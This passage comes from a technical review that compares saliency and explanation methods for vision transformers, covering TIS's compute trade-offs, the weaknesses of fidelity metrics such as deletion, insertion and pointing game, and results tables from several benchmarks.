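| 128 | 50% | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.784 |
| 1,024 | 12.5% | 2.2 | 0.29 | 0.573 |
| 128 | 12.5% | 0.3 | not reported | not reported |

Reducing the number of masks in TIS from 2,048 to 128 cuts the computation by a factor of 16, while insertion minus deletion falls by only 0.04 and pointing game accuracy by 4 percentage points. With 128 masks, TIS still scored higher on both measures than RISE with 4,000 masks (0.30 and 0.753) and ViT-CX (0.28 and 0.700).

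With random masks, a 16-fold cut would make the sampling error four times as large. TIS's masks aren't random, so this rule applies only loosely. With 128 groups, k-means averages about 72 of the 9,216 activation maps into each centroid, instead of 9. The centroids still reflect common patterns, but rare ones are lost in the averaging. A patch that only a rare pattern separates from its neighbours would then get the same score as them. This loss may be small on average but large for a particular image, so someone using 128 masks to study one surprising prediction should repeat the map with more.

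### Fewer tokens lose much more

Keeping 12.5% of the patches leaves about 24 visible in each run. This cuts the computation by a factor of four, but insertion minus deletion drops from 0.42 to 0.29 and pointing game accuracy from 0.823 to 0.573. Keeping half the patches and reducing the number of masks to 128 takes half as much computation as keeping 12.5% of the patches, and gives much better results. For a faster TIS map, it is therefore better to reduce the number of masks first.

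One likely reason is that the model often can't recognize an image from 24 patches, as Naseer and colleagues' tests with blacked-out patches suggest. If nearly every mask gives a low class score, the scores contain little information about which patches matter. The model's predictions from so few patches may also be a poor guide to how it classifies the full image.

Smaller masks also leave fewer scores to average for each patch. With 1,024 masks, a patch appears in about 125 on average, instead of 512. Doubling or quadrupling the number of masks would compensate for this, but it would cancel the reduction in computation and wouldn't make the fragments easier to recognize.

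### The fastest setting has no quality score

Englebert and colleagues' fastest setting uses only 128 masks and 12.5% of the patches. It took 0.31 seconds, less than Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, but they don't report the quality of its maps. Keeping only 12.5% of the patches already lowers pointing game accuracy to 0.573 with 1,024 masks, and the map is unlikely to be better with 128. TIS can therefore match the speed of these two gradient methods, but not with the quality that makes it attractive. Even its fastest setting took six times as long as Chefer and colleagues' later method.

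It also shows that further cuts would save little time. The setting takes about 30 times less computation than standard TIS, but it ran less than 7 times faster. Clustering, the first full run and small batches that don't fill the graphics card could explain the difference. If the total time is a fixed part plus a part proportional to the multiply-adds, the two timings imply a fixed part of about 0.25 seconds. By this estimate, TIS with 128 masks and half the patches would take about 0.5 seconds, close to Integrated Gradients, while losing little quality. That makes it the better candidate for a fast version of TIS.

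### Times for the older masking methods

Nishankar and colleagues measured the time per map for 13 methods, averaged over eight networks and 1,000 images. Occlusion took 11.0 seconds, LIME 1.49 and RISE 0.67. Integrated Gradients took 0.48 seconds, and the other gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM, took 21 to 40 milliseconds. Attention rollout and AttnLRP, which ran only on ViT-B/16, took 41 and 57 milliseconds.

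These numbers are a rough guide at best. The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and the average doesn't show how long a masking method takes on ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad appears faster than a plain gradient map (21 against 32 milliseconds), even though it has to compute gradient maps for several noisy copies of the image and average them.

The settings affect the time even more than the hardware does. The RISE maps that took 0.67 seconds each probably used far fewer than 4,000 masks, since 4,000 would leave only 0.17 milliseconds per mask, compared with 3.9 in Englebert and colleagues' tests. Occlusion can also take much less than 11 seconds. Removing each of ViT-Base's 196 patches once takes 197 runs, or about 0.8 seconds at RISE's speed on the RTX 3070. Moving a small window a few pixels at a time takes many more runs and has no benefit for a model that reads whole patches.

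Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the perturbation methods give little practical gain for the large amount of computation they need. That may be true of the three they tested, but they didn't include TIS or ViT-CX.

### Who can wait two seconds

Two seconds per image is acceptable when a person is going to look at each map, because interpreting the map will take longer than that. A developer inspecting 300 misclassified photographs would need about 10 minutes to compute the maps with TIS on the RTX 3070. A doctor who asks for an explanation of a single scan could probably wait two seconds too.

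Mapping all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on the RTX 3070 would take about 28 hours with TIS, almost nine days with RISE, and about 42 minutes with Chefer and colleagues' later method. A research group could run TIS overnight on a few graphics cards, because every image and mask is independent, but repeating this after every change to the model would be harder to justify.

Methods that need many passes through the model are too slow for live video. At 30 frames per second, each map has to be ready in 33 milliseconds, which leaves time for only one or a few passes. Masking at the last layer comes closer to this speed, and trained explainers can be fast enough, with the drawbacks described earlier.

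Englebert and colleagues acknowledge that the number of forward passes limits perturbation-based methods on low-power and embedded devices. A device that sustains one trillion operations per second would need about 18 seconds for a standard TIS map and more than two minutes for RISE. With 128 masks and half the patches, TIS would take a little over 2 seconds, which could be fast enough for an occasional check but not to explain every prediction.

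## How fidelity is tested, and where the tests fail

Most of the comparisons so far, including the one behind the choice of a faster TIS setting, rely on deletion and insertion scores. Both scores come from running the model on altered images, which require a fill value. Any bias that the fill introduces into a masking method can therefore also enter the test of that method.

### The best ranking depends on the fill

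A linear model makes the problem easy to see. If the class score is $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, replacing pixel $i$ with the fill value $r$ lowers the score by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r) .$$

The deletion score is lowest when the map ranks pixels by how much removing each one lowers the model's score. Suppose pixel A has a value of 0.6 and a weight of 3, and pixel B has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1. With black fill ($r = 0$), removing A lowers the model's score by 1.8 and removing B lowers it by 0.9, so the best map ranks A first. With grey fill ($r = 0.5$), the drops for the same model and image are 0.3 and 0.4, so the best map ranks B first.

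Occlusion computes exactly this drop with its own fill. On a linear model, it therefore gets the best possible deletion score if the test uses the same fill. *Back to the Baseline* proves that RISE, Integrated Gradients and gradient times pixel value are also optimal when the fill is zero.

A companion proof is meant to show that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel, but it has a sign error. Adding such noise to a pixel with weight $w_i$ raises the score by $w_i/2$ on average, so altering the pixels with the largest weights first gives the worst deletion score. The result would hold if the test subtracted the noise. The error doesn't affect the broader conclusion that no ranking is best for every fill, even for a model without interactions, because the best order depends only on the weights, not on the pixel values,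 whether the noise is added or subtracted.

A deletion curve ends at an image that consists only of fill, and an insertion curve starts from one. Such an image isn't neutral. *Back to the Baseline* tested this on ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, which confidently predicted some class for most of the fills.

### Scoring by dropped tokens

Englebert and colleagues warn that filling removed patches with replacement pixels can distort the results of metrics as well as saliency methods. Their method, TIS, drops tokens instead when it makes a map, but they score the map using four kinds of fill. Because these tests don't drop tokens, they give TIS no built-in advantage, and they can't show whether dropping tokens is a better way to remove a patch.

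A deletion test could instead drop the patches' tokens, one at a time in order of saliency, to show how the class score depends on the patches when nothing replaces them. A full curve would take 197 runs on progressively shorter sequences, about as much computation as 97 runs on the whole image. Every map would have to rank whole patches, so a method couldn't improve its score by scattering its removals over individual pixels.

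Such a test might favour TIS, which uses the same operation. The advantage would be partial, because TIS runs the model on sets of exactly 98 patches, while the curve also covers sets of 180 and 10. Nearly empty images would still be unusual inputs, and the curve would end at the model's prediction from the class token alone.

Jain and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ViT-S, removing the top-ranked patches by dropping their tokens. The test distinguished the model's own LIME map from a random ranking. Covert and colleagues used a similar test, computing deletion scores with a classifier fine-tuned to ignore missing patches. Both studies predate TIS, so neither shows how its maps would score.

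### The jacamar

Englebert and colleagues looked more closely at deletion because Integrated Gradients beat TIS on it. In their example, a photograph of a jacamar (a tropical bird), the test has removed 22% of the pixels after 50 of its 224 steps. The removed pixels cover the bird when the test follows the TIS map. They are spread all over the image when it follows Integrated Gradients, and a person can still make out the bird's shape. Yet the class score fell faster with Integrated Gradients, so its map scored better on this measure.

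The scattered pixels may be what the model is sensitive to. A network can fail to recognize a bird that a person still sees. Englebert and colleagues say the result isn't surprising, since gradients identify the pixels that most influence the output.

Alternatively, the test may reward images unlike any the model has learned to classify. In ViT-Base, removing 22% of the pixels as whole patches would take out about 44 patches and leave roughly 150 untouched. Removing the same number of pixels evenly across the image would change about 57 of the 256 pixels in every patch, corrupting all 196 patches. The score may then fall because every token is slightly wrong, regardless of what the map shows about the bird.

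A control that removes the same number of pixels, equally scattered but chosen at random, could help separate these explanations. If the class score fell almost as fast, most of the damage would come from the scattering rather than the choice of pixels.

On ViT-Base, Integrated Gradients had the best insertion score of 11 methods when the test started from a blurred image (0.69), but the worst when it started from a mean-colour, black or random fill (0.15 to 0.19). A blurred image already contains the jacamar's colours and rough shape, so the inserted pixels only have to sharpen it. With the other fills, the inserted pixels are the only information about the bird, and the model recognizes it poorly from them. Integrated Gradients therefore seems to select pixels that disrupt the prediction when changed, rather than pixels from which the model can recognize the bird.

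Both explanations can be partly true. Integrated Gradients may better show how fragile the prediction is, and TIS may better show which part of the photograph contains the jacamar, but a deletion score doesn't distinguish these uses.

### Why insertion looks steadier

*Back to the Baseline* found that changing the fill made the deletion ranking on a vision transformer unreliable and affected the insertion ranking slightly less. A larger experiment on ResNet-50, with 11 fills and 14,000 explanations, suggests why. The insertion ranking was much steadier in that experiment, but for a bad reason.

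The researchers measured how far each altered image was from the training data by comparing the model's internal features for that image with its features for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, so it mainly rewards maps that bring the image closer to the training distribution in a few steps. The same maps tend to do this well with every fill, which keeps the ranking stable but doesn't make it a better measure of fidelity.

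Rankings by insertion minus deletion still depend on the fill. On ResNet-50, they changed across ten fills. TIS and AHA also look better on this difference than on other summaries, so narrow leads on it deserve little weight. A large lead is more believable if it holds when the fill changes. In Englebert and colleagues' results for ViT-Base, TIS ranked first on the difference with three of the four fills and second with the other, blur.

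A better fill must remove information without making the image too unusual. The fills in common use do better on one of these and worse on the other. Inpainting, in which a generative model paints a plausible replacement, can put back the information that was removed. If a classifier recognizes a husky by the snow around it and the test removes that snow, the inpainting model may paint more snow. The class score then stays high even though the map correctly marked the snow as important.

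*Back to the Baseline* instead searches for an image that produces zero activations just before the classification head, and reports a better trade-off than with existing fills. This image differs from model to model, which makes sense if the aim is to show the model nothing it recognizes, but scores for two models would then be computed with different fills.

### Faithfulness correlation

Deletion and insertion follow a map's own order. Faithfulness correlation instead changes random sets of pixels and asks whether the sets with more total saliency cause larger drops. If $a_j$ is the saliency of pixel $j$ and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with the pixels in $S$ replaced, it is

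$$\mathrm{corr}_S\Bigl(\textstyle\sum_{j \in S} a_j,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr) .$$

A value near 1 means the map predicts the drops well, and a value near 0 means it doesn't predict them at all. In their 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues found average values between −0.072 and 0.085 across 13 methods and eight networks. The differences in performance among the 11 methods that ran on every network were not statistically significant ($p = 0.57$).

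The settings probably explain much of this. Each measurement used 20 sets of 224 pixels. Each set covers 0.45% of the image, or about one pixel per patch, so no patch ever disappears and the test mostly measures how the model reacts to specks. Twenty sets are also very few. With 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, chance gives a correlation with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The benchmark's scores for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, so they look as they would if the maps and the drops were unrelated.

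Many of the averages over 1,000 images are more than 0.02 from zero, which chance alone would rarely produce. But they change sign from one network to the next, so they don't give a usable ranking.

Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings, so it doesn't rule out a version that drops random sets of whole patches, which would suit masking methods much better.

The benchmark also includes the faithfulness estimate, which removes 448 pixels at a time. It separated the methods somewhat more, but the result lost significance after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.055$). On ViT-B/16, RISE and occlusion had the highest values. They may be more faithful, or the test may favour them because they also work by hiding pixels.

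### Agreement with Shapley values

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing faithfulness correlation with two other checks. The first is conservation, which means that a map's values should add up to the class score. This suits relevance propagation but not RISE or TIS, whose patch averages are not designed to sum to a particular value. The second compares the map with sampled Shapley values.

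To run the test, the researchers divide the image into segments and estimate each segment's Shapley value by adding the segments in random order. They then use Spearman correlation to compare how these values and the map rank the segments. They tested five methods on 50 images, with 64 random orders per image. The largest gap was on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose form of attention needs less computation, where HiLRP, their own relevance propagation method, scored 0.417 and Grad-CAM scored 0.077. On the other two networks, HiLRP's lead over Grad-CAM was within the margin of error.

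This reference distinguishes between maps that faithfulness correlation could not. It averages over sets of every size and changes whole segments instead of specks. But the experiment included neither a masking method nor a plain ViT. The paper and the 2026 benchmark have the same lead author, so they aren't independent evidence against faithfulness correlation.

Computing Shapley values as a reference requires class scores on partial images, so the choice of how to fill or drop the missing segments can change the reference. On a ViT, the values could be computed by dropping tokens, but 64 orders of 196 patches would take 12,544 runs, and the result could still be noisy. If a patch's contribution varied between orders with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error would be 0.006. The average contribution per patch would be at most about 0.005, because the contributions add up to no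 more than 1. Using larger segments reduces this problem but prevents the test from measuring differences between neighbouring patches.

A masking method's agreement with Shapley values depends partly on which estimator it uses. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values directly, and RISE estimates a closely related quantity. A map that shows one sufficient set of patches, such as DD-CAM's, could score badly without being wrong, because it isn't meant to estimate Shapley values.

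### Finding the object

The pointing game doesn't alter the image, so it needs no fill. But random points can score high, because each hits the object's box with a probability equal to the share of the image that the box covers. In the images used by Nishankar and colleagues, boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and random points scored 0.61. A method that scores 0.80 on these images is therefore only about halfway between the chance score and a perfect score. The chance score is lower in Englebert and colleagues' results because they left out the largest boxes.

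The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map and the object's exact outline $O$:

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in O} a_j}{\sum_j a_j} .$$

The energy-based pointing game measures the share of a map's total saliency, or energy, that lies inside the object's outline. A uniform map scores 0.18 on the benchmark's images. None of the six gradient and Grad-CAM methods tested scored above 0.60 on any network. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the ordinary pointing game but 0.51 in the energy-based version, so nearly half its energy lay outside the object.

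The benchmark didn't apply this version to masking methods, and doing so would need care because their averages have no natural zero. Suppose an object covers 18% of the image, its patches average 0.6, and all background patches average 0.5. The raw map scores 0.21. Rescaling it so that the lowest value becomes 0 raises the score to 1.00. If a single background patch then drops to 0.3 in the raw map, it becomes the new zero and the rescaled score falls to about 0.25, although the other raw values are the same. Deletion and insertion scores would barely change, because the order of the patches is almost unchanged.

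Even a perfect localization score wouldn't establish that a map is faithful. A faithful map may score poorly because it highlights something outside the object, as when a classifier recognizes cars by the road. A map can also score well without using the model. Nishankar and colleagues tested a fixed bright spot in the centre, which ignores both the image and the classifier. It reached the maximum score in the pointing game and beat most real methods in average precision, another measure of overlap with the object. Localization scores can reveal a badly misplaced map only if there is separate evidence that the model relies on the object.

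### Max-sensitivity

Max-sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image barely does. If $\Phi(x)$ is the map for image $x$ and $\delta$ a perturbation of size at most $r$, it is

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert \Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi(x) \rVert}{\lVert \Phi(x) \rVert} .$$

A value of 0.1 means that the largest change was a tenth the size of the map. In practice, the program tries a few random perturbations and keeps the largest change. Englebert and colleagues used ten perturbations, and Nishankar and colleagues used three. Adding more can raise the result but never lower it, and both samples are likely too small to find the true maximum.

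The absolute scores depend heavily on such details. RISE scored 0.009 on ViT in Englebert and colleagues' tests and 0.186 on ViT-B/16 in the benchmark, though it was among the steadiest methods in both. Grad-CAM scored 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the benchmark but 0.27 in a rerun with a different implementation.

Rescaling might account for part of the difference in RISE's scores. If a raw map has values between 0.45 and 0.55, a change of 0.01 is about 2% of a typical value. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 turns that change into 0.1, a much larger share.

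A stable map is not necessarily faithful. A blank grey map that never changes would have a perfect score of 0, and attention rollout, whose maps were nearly flat, was very stable in the benchmark. A map should also change if the perturbation changes what the model relies on.

TIS may also be unstable because K-means can produce different masks for the same image. Running TIS twice on an unperturbed image would show how much of its max-sensitivity (0.156 on ViT) comes from clustering.

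### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes maps for the training and test images, replaces the top-ranked pixels in all of them, trains a new model, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on images that contain the fill, the fill alone should no longer cause errors. A large loss of accuracy suggests that the map found pixels with important information.

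The test then measures the new model instead of the one that produced the maps. Suppose the original model recognizes sheep only by their faces, and a map correctly marks the faces. After ROAR removes them, the new model can learn to use the wool, so its accuracy hardly drops and the correct map scores poorly. A map can also score well wrongly, by marking information that the original model ignored but the new one needs. Covert and colleagues found that the shape of the removed regions can also reveal the class.

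ROAR is especially slow for masking methods. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so computing their TIS maps on the RTX 3070 would take about 30 days, and RISE maps would take over seven months. ROAR also requires training a new model for each method and each share of pixels removed.

Training one model on images with random patches missing takes much less compute, and it lets every method share the same evaluator. Because the patches are removed at random, the model also doesn't learn to associate a particular mask outline with a class. But the maps should then explain the retrained model, or the test again compares two different classifiers.

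### Randomising the weights

A saliency map should change if the model loses what it has learned. The weight randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the maps. A related test trains the model on random labels. *Back to the Baseline* summarises these tests as exposing methods whose maps depend only on the input image. An edge detector, for example, would fail because its output does not depend on the model.

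Masking methods should usually pass the randomisation test because they weight each mask by the model's output. When the model's parameters are randomised, the class score will often be nearly the same for every mask. If it is exactly $\mu$ for every mask, the coverage-corrected average is $\mu$ for every patch and the map is flat. Without the correction, the coverage term derived earlier remains, and the map shows only coverage. If the masks follow the outlines of objects, that map can look convincing even though the model is untrained. The randomisation test is therefore a good way to catch coverage bias.

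Saliency maps from a random network are easy to misread after rescaling. The scores still differ slightly in practice, and stretching them to run from 0 to 1 produces a map with full contrast. Maps from TIS and ViT-CX could even show something like an object, because patches that look alike produce similar activations even in a random network. The range of the scores before rescaling would show that the pattern is negligible.

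Passing the test only shows that a map depends on the weights. A method could multiply a random pattern by the class score and still pass if the test compares the maps before rescaling. A failure is more informative. For example, AHA's unrefined maps would fail because they don't depend on the classifier's current weights.

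## Comparison with gradient-based methods

A gradient measures how fast the class score changes when a pixel, or a value inside the model, changes by a tiny amount, while masking measures how much the score changes when whole patches are removed. In a linear model, the gradient would exactly predict the effect of removing a patch. A vision transformer is far from linear, so a patch can matter a lot by one measure and very little by the other.

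### A tiny change against a removal

Suppose a two-class model's logit for "sheep" is $z = 7t - 1$, where $t$ is the visibility of one patch, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible). The probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives 0.998 for the full image. The gradient at that point is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 7\,p\,(1-p) \approx 0.017 ,$$

which suggests that the patch hardly matters. But hiding the patch lowers the logit to −1 and the probability to 0.27, a drop of 0.73. The probability had saturated: it was so close to 1 that a small loss of evidence barely moved it.

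The gradient of the logit avoids this problem, since it is 7, the same as the drop in the logit. But it doesn't help when the saturation happens inside the network. Suppose the logit contains a term $\min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the visibilities of two patches and either patch alone is enough to maximize the term. When both are visible, the gradient of this term is zero for each. Occluding one patch at a time also fails, but masks that sometimes hide both patches give them credit.

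A gradient can also be far too large. If the score is $t + 0.01\sin(1000t)$, hiding the patch changes it by about 1, but the gradient can be anywhere from −9 to 11, depending on the exact value of $t$.

Masking only partly avoids saturation. Xie and colleagues found that most masks score close to 1 on some images, and on those images a masking method also has to rank patches by small differences in score.

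### What the gradient-based methods compute

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, to the real image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha .$$

Integrated gradients gives values that add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline. For the score $\min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ go from 0 to 1 as two patches are restored together, the gradient for each patch is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each patch gets 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

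Integrated Gradients and masking don't always agree. If the score is $a^2 b$, Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to the first patch and 1/3 to the second, even though removing either one brings the score to zero. The split is uneven because Integrated Gradients uses partly dimmed images, which token dropping never tests. Integrated Gradients also gives zero to any pixel that equals the baseline. With a black baseline, the black sheep in the earlier "cow" example would get almost no credit, however much the model relied on it.

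SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the image with random noise $\epsilon_i$ added:

$$\mathrm{SG}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_i)}{\partial x_j} .$$

In the rippled example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 averages the ripples away and leaves a gradient of about 1. With the same noise, the gradient of $\min(1, a+b)$ remains zero, because $a + b$ stays close to 2, where the score is flat.

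Grad-CAM works on activation maps. It averages the gradient of the class score over all $n$ positions of map $A^k$ to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_j}, \qquad \mathrm{GC}_j = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_j\Bigr) .$$

For example, one map might have a weight of 0.5 and values of 2 on a dog and 0 on the grass, while another has a weight of −0.2 and values of 0 on the dog and 3 on the grass. The weighted sum is 1 on the dog and −0.6 on the grass, and the negative value is set to 0. In a ViT, the classification head reads only the class token, so the patch tokens that leave the last layer have no gradient. Nishankar and colleagues therefore take the patch tokens from the normalization step at the start of that layer.

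Chefer and colleagues' later method changes the rollout recursion so that it depends on the class. With $\nabla A_\ell$ as the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights in layer $\ell$, it computes

$$R_\ell = \Bigl(I + \mathrm{mean}_h\bigl[\max(0,\, \nabla A_\ell \odot A_\ell)\bigr]\Bigr) R_{\ell-1} ,$$

where the mean is over heads. Their first method has the same structure, but multiplies the gradient by relevance scores instead of by $A_\ell$. The gradient also repairs part of what raw attention leaves out, because a large weight on a nearly empty value vector gets a small gradient.

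Two other methods combine attention with Integrated Gradients. Transition Attention Maps (TAM) treats the attention matrices as the steps of a Markov chain and weights the result by Integrated Gradients at the last attention step. Bidirectional Transformers (BT) multiplies a similar gradient map by an estimate of how the input patches contributed to the last layer's tokens. BT has a head version (BT-H) and a token version (BT-T).

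AttnLRP starts with the logit as the total relevance and divides it backward through the network. In a linear layer, if input $j$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to output $i$, it receives the share $z_{ij}/\sum_k z_{ik}$ of that output's relevance. Where attention weights multiply values, each side receives half. For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a first-order approximation. If $Z_{ij}$ is the attention score before the softmax, the rule that Nishankar and colleagues give works out to

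$$R(Z_{ij}) = Z_{ij}\Bigl(R(A_{ij}) - A_{ij}\sum_k R(A_{ik})\Bigr) .$$

This step can lose relevance. If all the scores in a row are equal, the results add up to zero. In an ablation in Nishankar and colleagues' HiLRP paper, AttnLRP's rule kept 29% of the relevance, while a simpler rule that treats the attention weights as fixed kept 82%.

### TIS against ten other methods

Englebert and colleagues compared TIS with ten methods on 5,000 ImageNet images, except in the pointing game, where they used the smaller set without large boxes. In these tables, insertion and deletion use the mean colour as the fill, and the two difference columns give insertion minus deletion. Higher scores are better except for deletion and max-sensitivity, where lower is better.

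ViT-Base:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference, mean colour | Difference, blur | Pointing | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.823 | 0.156 |
| ViT-CX | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.700 | 0.172 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.753 | 0.009 |
| BT-H | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.855 | 0.620 |
| BT-T | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.846 | 0.062 |
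| TAM | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.737 | 0.060 |
| Chefer, first | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.768 | 0.752 |
| Chefer, later | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.727 | 0.082 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.633 | 0.891 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.499 | 0.412 |
| Attention rollout | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.127 | 0.144 |

DeiT-Base:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference, mean colour | Difference, blur | Pointing | Max-sensitivity |
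|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.825 | 0.162 |
| ViT-CX | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.700 | 0.173 |
| RISE | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.766 | 0.011 |
| BT-H | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.775 | 0.088 |
| BT-T | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.755 | 0.086 |
| TAM | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.635 | 0.085 |
| Chefer, first | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.748 | 1.017 |
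| Chefer, later | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.654 | 0.087 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.297 | 0.827 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.742 | 0.218 |
| Attention rollout | 0.37 | 0.41 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.118 | 0.143 |

TIS has the largest difference between insertion and deletion scores on both models with mean colour, black and random fills. With blur, Integrated Gradients leads and TIS comes second. The BT methods do better than TIS in the pointing game on ViT, but not on DeiT. RISE is by far the most stable method. Englebert and colleagues rank TIS second on deletion, behind only Integrated Gradients, but on DeiT SmoothGrad also beats TIS with every fill except blur.

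BT is the strongest gradient-based competitor to TIS. On ViT, BT-T scores 0.09 lower than TIS on the difference with mean colour, but it is slightly better at pointing and its maps are more than twice as stable.

In the ViT-CX row for ViT, the printed differences between insertion and deletion scores don't match the scores themselves. With the mean colour, 0.51 minus 0.20 is 0.31, but the table gives 0.28. With random fill, the difference is 0.21, but the table gives 0.35. Five of the row's eight insertion and deletion scores are identical to ViT-CX's scores on DeiT, and the other three are identical to TAM's scores on ViT in the row below, so a copying mistake seems likely. The earlier comparison of ViT-CX with RISE on ViT-Base used these scores, so it is weak evidence. In the DeiT row, the differences match the scores.

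BT-H's max-sensitivity of 0.620 on ViT also looks like a misprint. The paper's text ranks BT-H between TAM (0.060) and Chefer and colleagues' later method (0.082), so the intended value is probably 0.062.

### The same methods score differently elsewhere

Xie and colleagues tested many of the same methods on the same kind of model. Their pointing game results for ViT-B/16 agree with Englebert and colleagues' for some methods and contradict them for others:

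| Method | Xie and colleagues | Englebert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| Chefer, first | 77.1% | 76.8% |
| Chefer, later | 70.9% | 72.7% |
| TAM | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| ViT-CX | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 17.0% | 49.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Attention rollout | 60.9% | 12.7% |

The first four methods differ by at most about four percentage points, so the choice of images can't explain gaps of 16 to 53 points for the others. Differences in implementation are a more likely cause. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad give each pixel three signed values, one per colour channel. If these are 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1, their sum is 0.2, but the sum of their absolute values is 1.8. The same pixel could therefore be unremarkable in a map that uses plain sums and the highest point in one that uses absolute values. Rollout implementations can also differ, because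 they can combine the attention heads by average, minimum or maximum.

The deletion results on DeiT also conflict. Xie and colleagues found ViT-CX better than Integrated Gradients (0.211 against 0.259, where lower is better), while Englebert and colleagues found the reverse when they filled the deleted areas with the mean colour (0.20 for ViT-CX against 0.14 for Integrated Gradients).

The ViT-CX and TIS groups each rank their own method first on most measures. ViT-CX leads in all nine of Xie and colleagues' main comparisons (three models, three measures). TIS leads on insertion with three of four fills on each model. This can happen without cheating, because people know best how to set up the method they developed. A comparison by a third group is stronger evidence, even if that group has its own method to promote. In the AHA experiments, Schinagl and colleagues also found TIS well ahead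 of ViT-CX, so that ordering is fairly credible.

### The August 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues doesn't introduce a method of its own, but it leaves out TIS and ViT-CX. On ViT-B/16, the results for its 13 methods were:

| Method | Pointing | Max-sensitivity | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.939 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.87 | 1.677 | −0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.699 | −0.034 |
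| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.926 | −0.025 |
| Occlusion | 0.76 | 0.995 | 0.079 |
| VarGrad | 0.76 | 16.413 | −0.039 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.186 | 0.089 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.70 | 1.420 | 0.025 |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 2.692 | −0.050 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 1.110 | 0.016 |
| Gradient times input | 0.64 | 3.291 | −0.083 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.090 | −0.120 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 17.176 | 0.015 |

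VarGrad uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately. In the pointing game, the methods in the lower half of the table do little better than random points, which score 0.61.

The masking methods perform very differently from one another. LIME scores much better than RISE on pointing, but RISE's maps are about nine times as stable. RISE's maps may be stable partly because they are so even. On ViT-B/16, RISE and rollout had the most stable maps by max-sensitivity, and also the most even maps by the benchmark's measure of concentration.

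Grad-CAM's lead in pointing is uncertain. It scored 0.56 in the energy-based version, the best of the six gradient methods tested, but that test left out the masking methods. Its score also depends on the implementation. Xie and colleagues measured only 50.5% for Grad-CAM on ViT-B, and a different choice of layer could account for part of the gap.

A method's pointing rank on one model poorly predicts its rank on another. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. Grad-CAM had the best pointing score, or tied for it, on five of the eight models but came last on EfficientViT-B2, with 0.55. That model uses linear attention, which replaces the softmax with an operation that needs less computation. The final features of the EfficientViT models were much flatter across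 the image than Swin's, so Grad-CAM's weighted sum formed a sharp peak in the wrong place.

LIME's pointing score was the most dependable across the eight models. It never fell below 0.80, while Grad-CAM's minimum was 0.55 and SmoothGrad's was 0.70. The three methods' average scores were almost equal, at 0.87 or 0.88.

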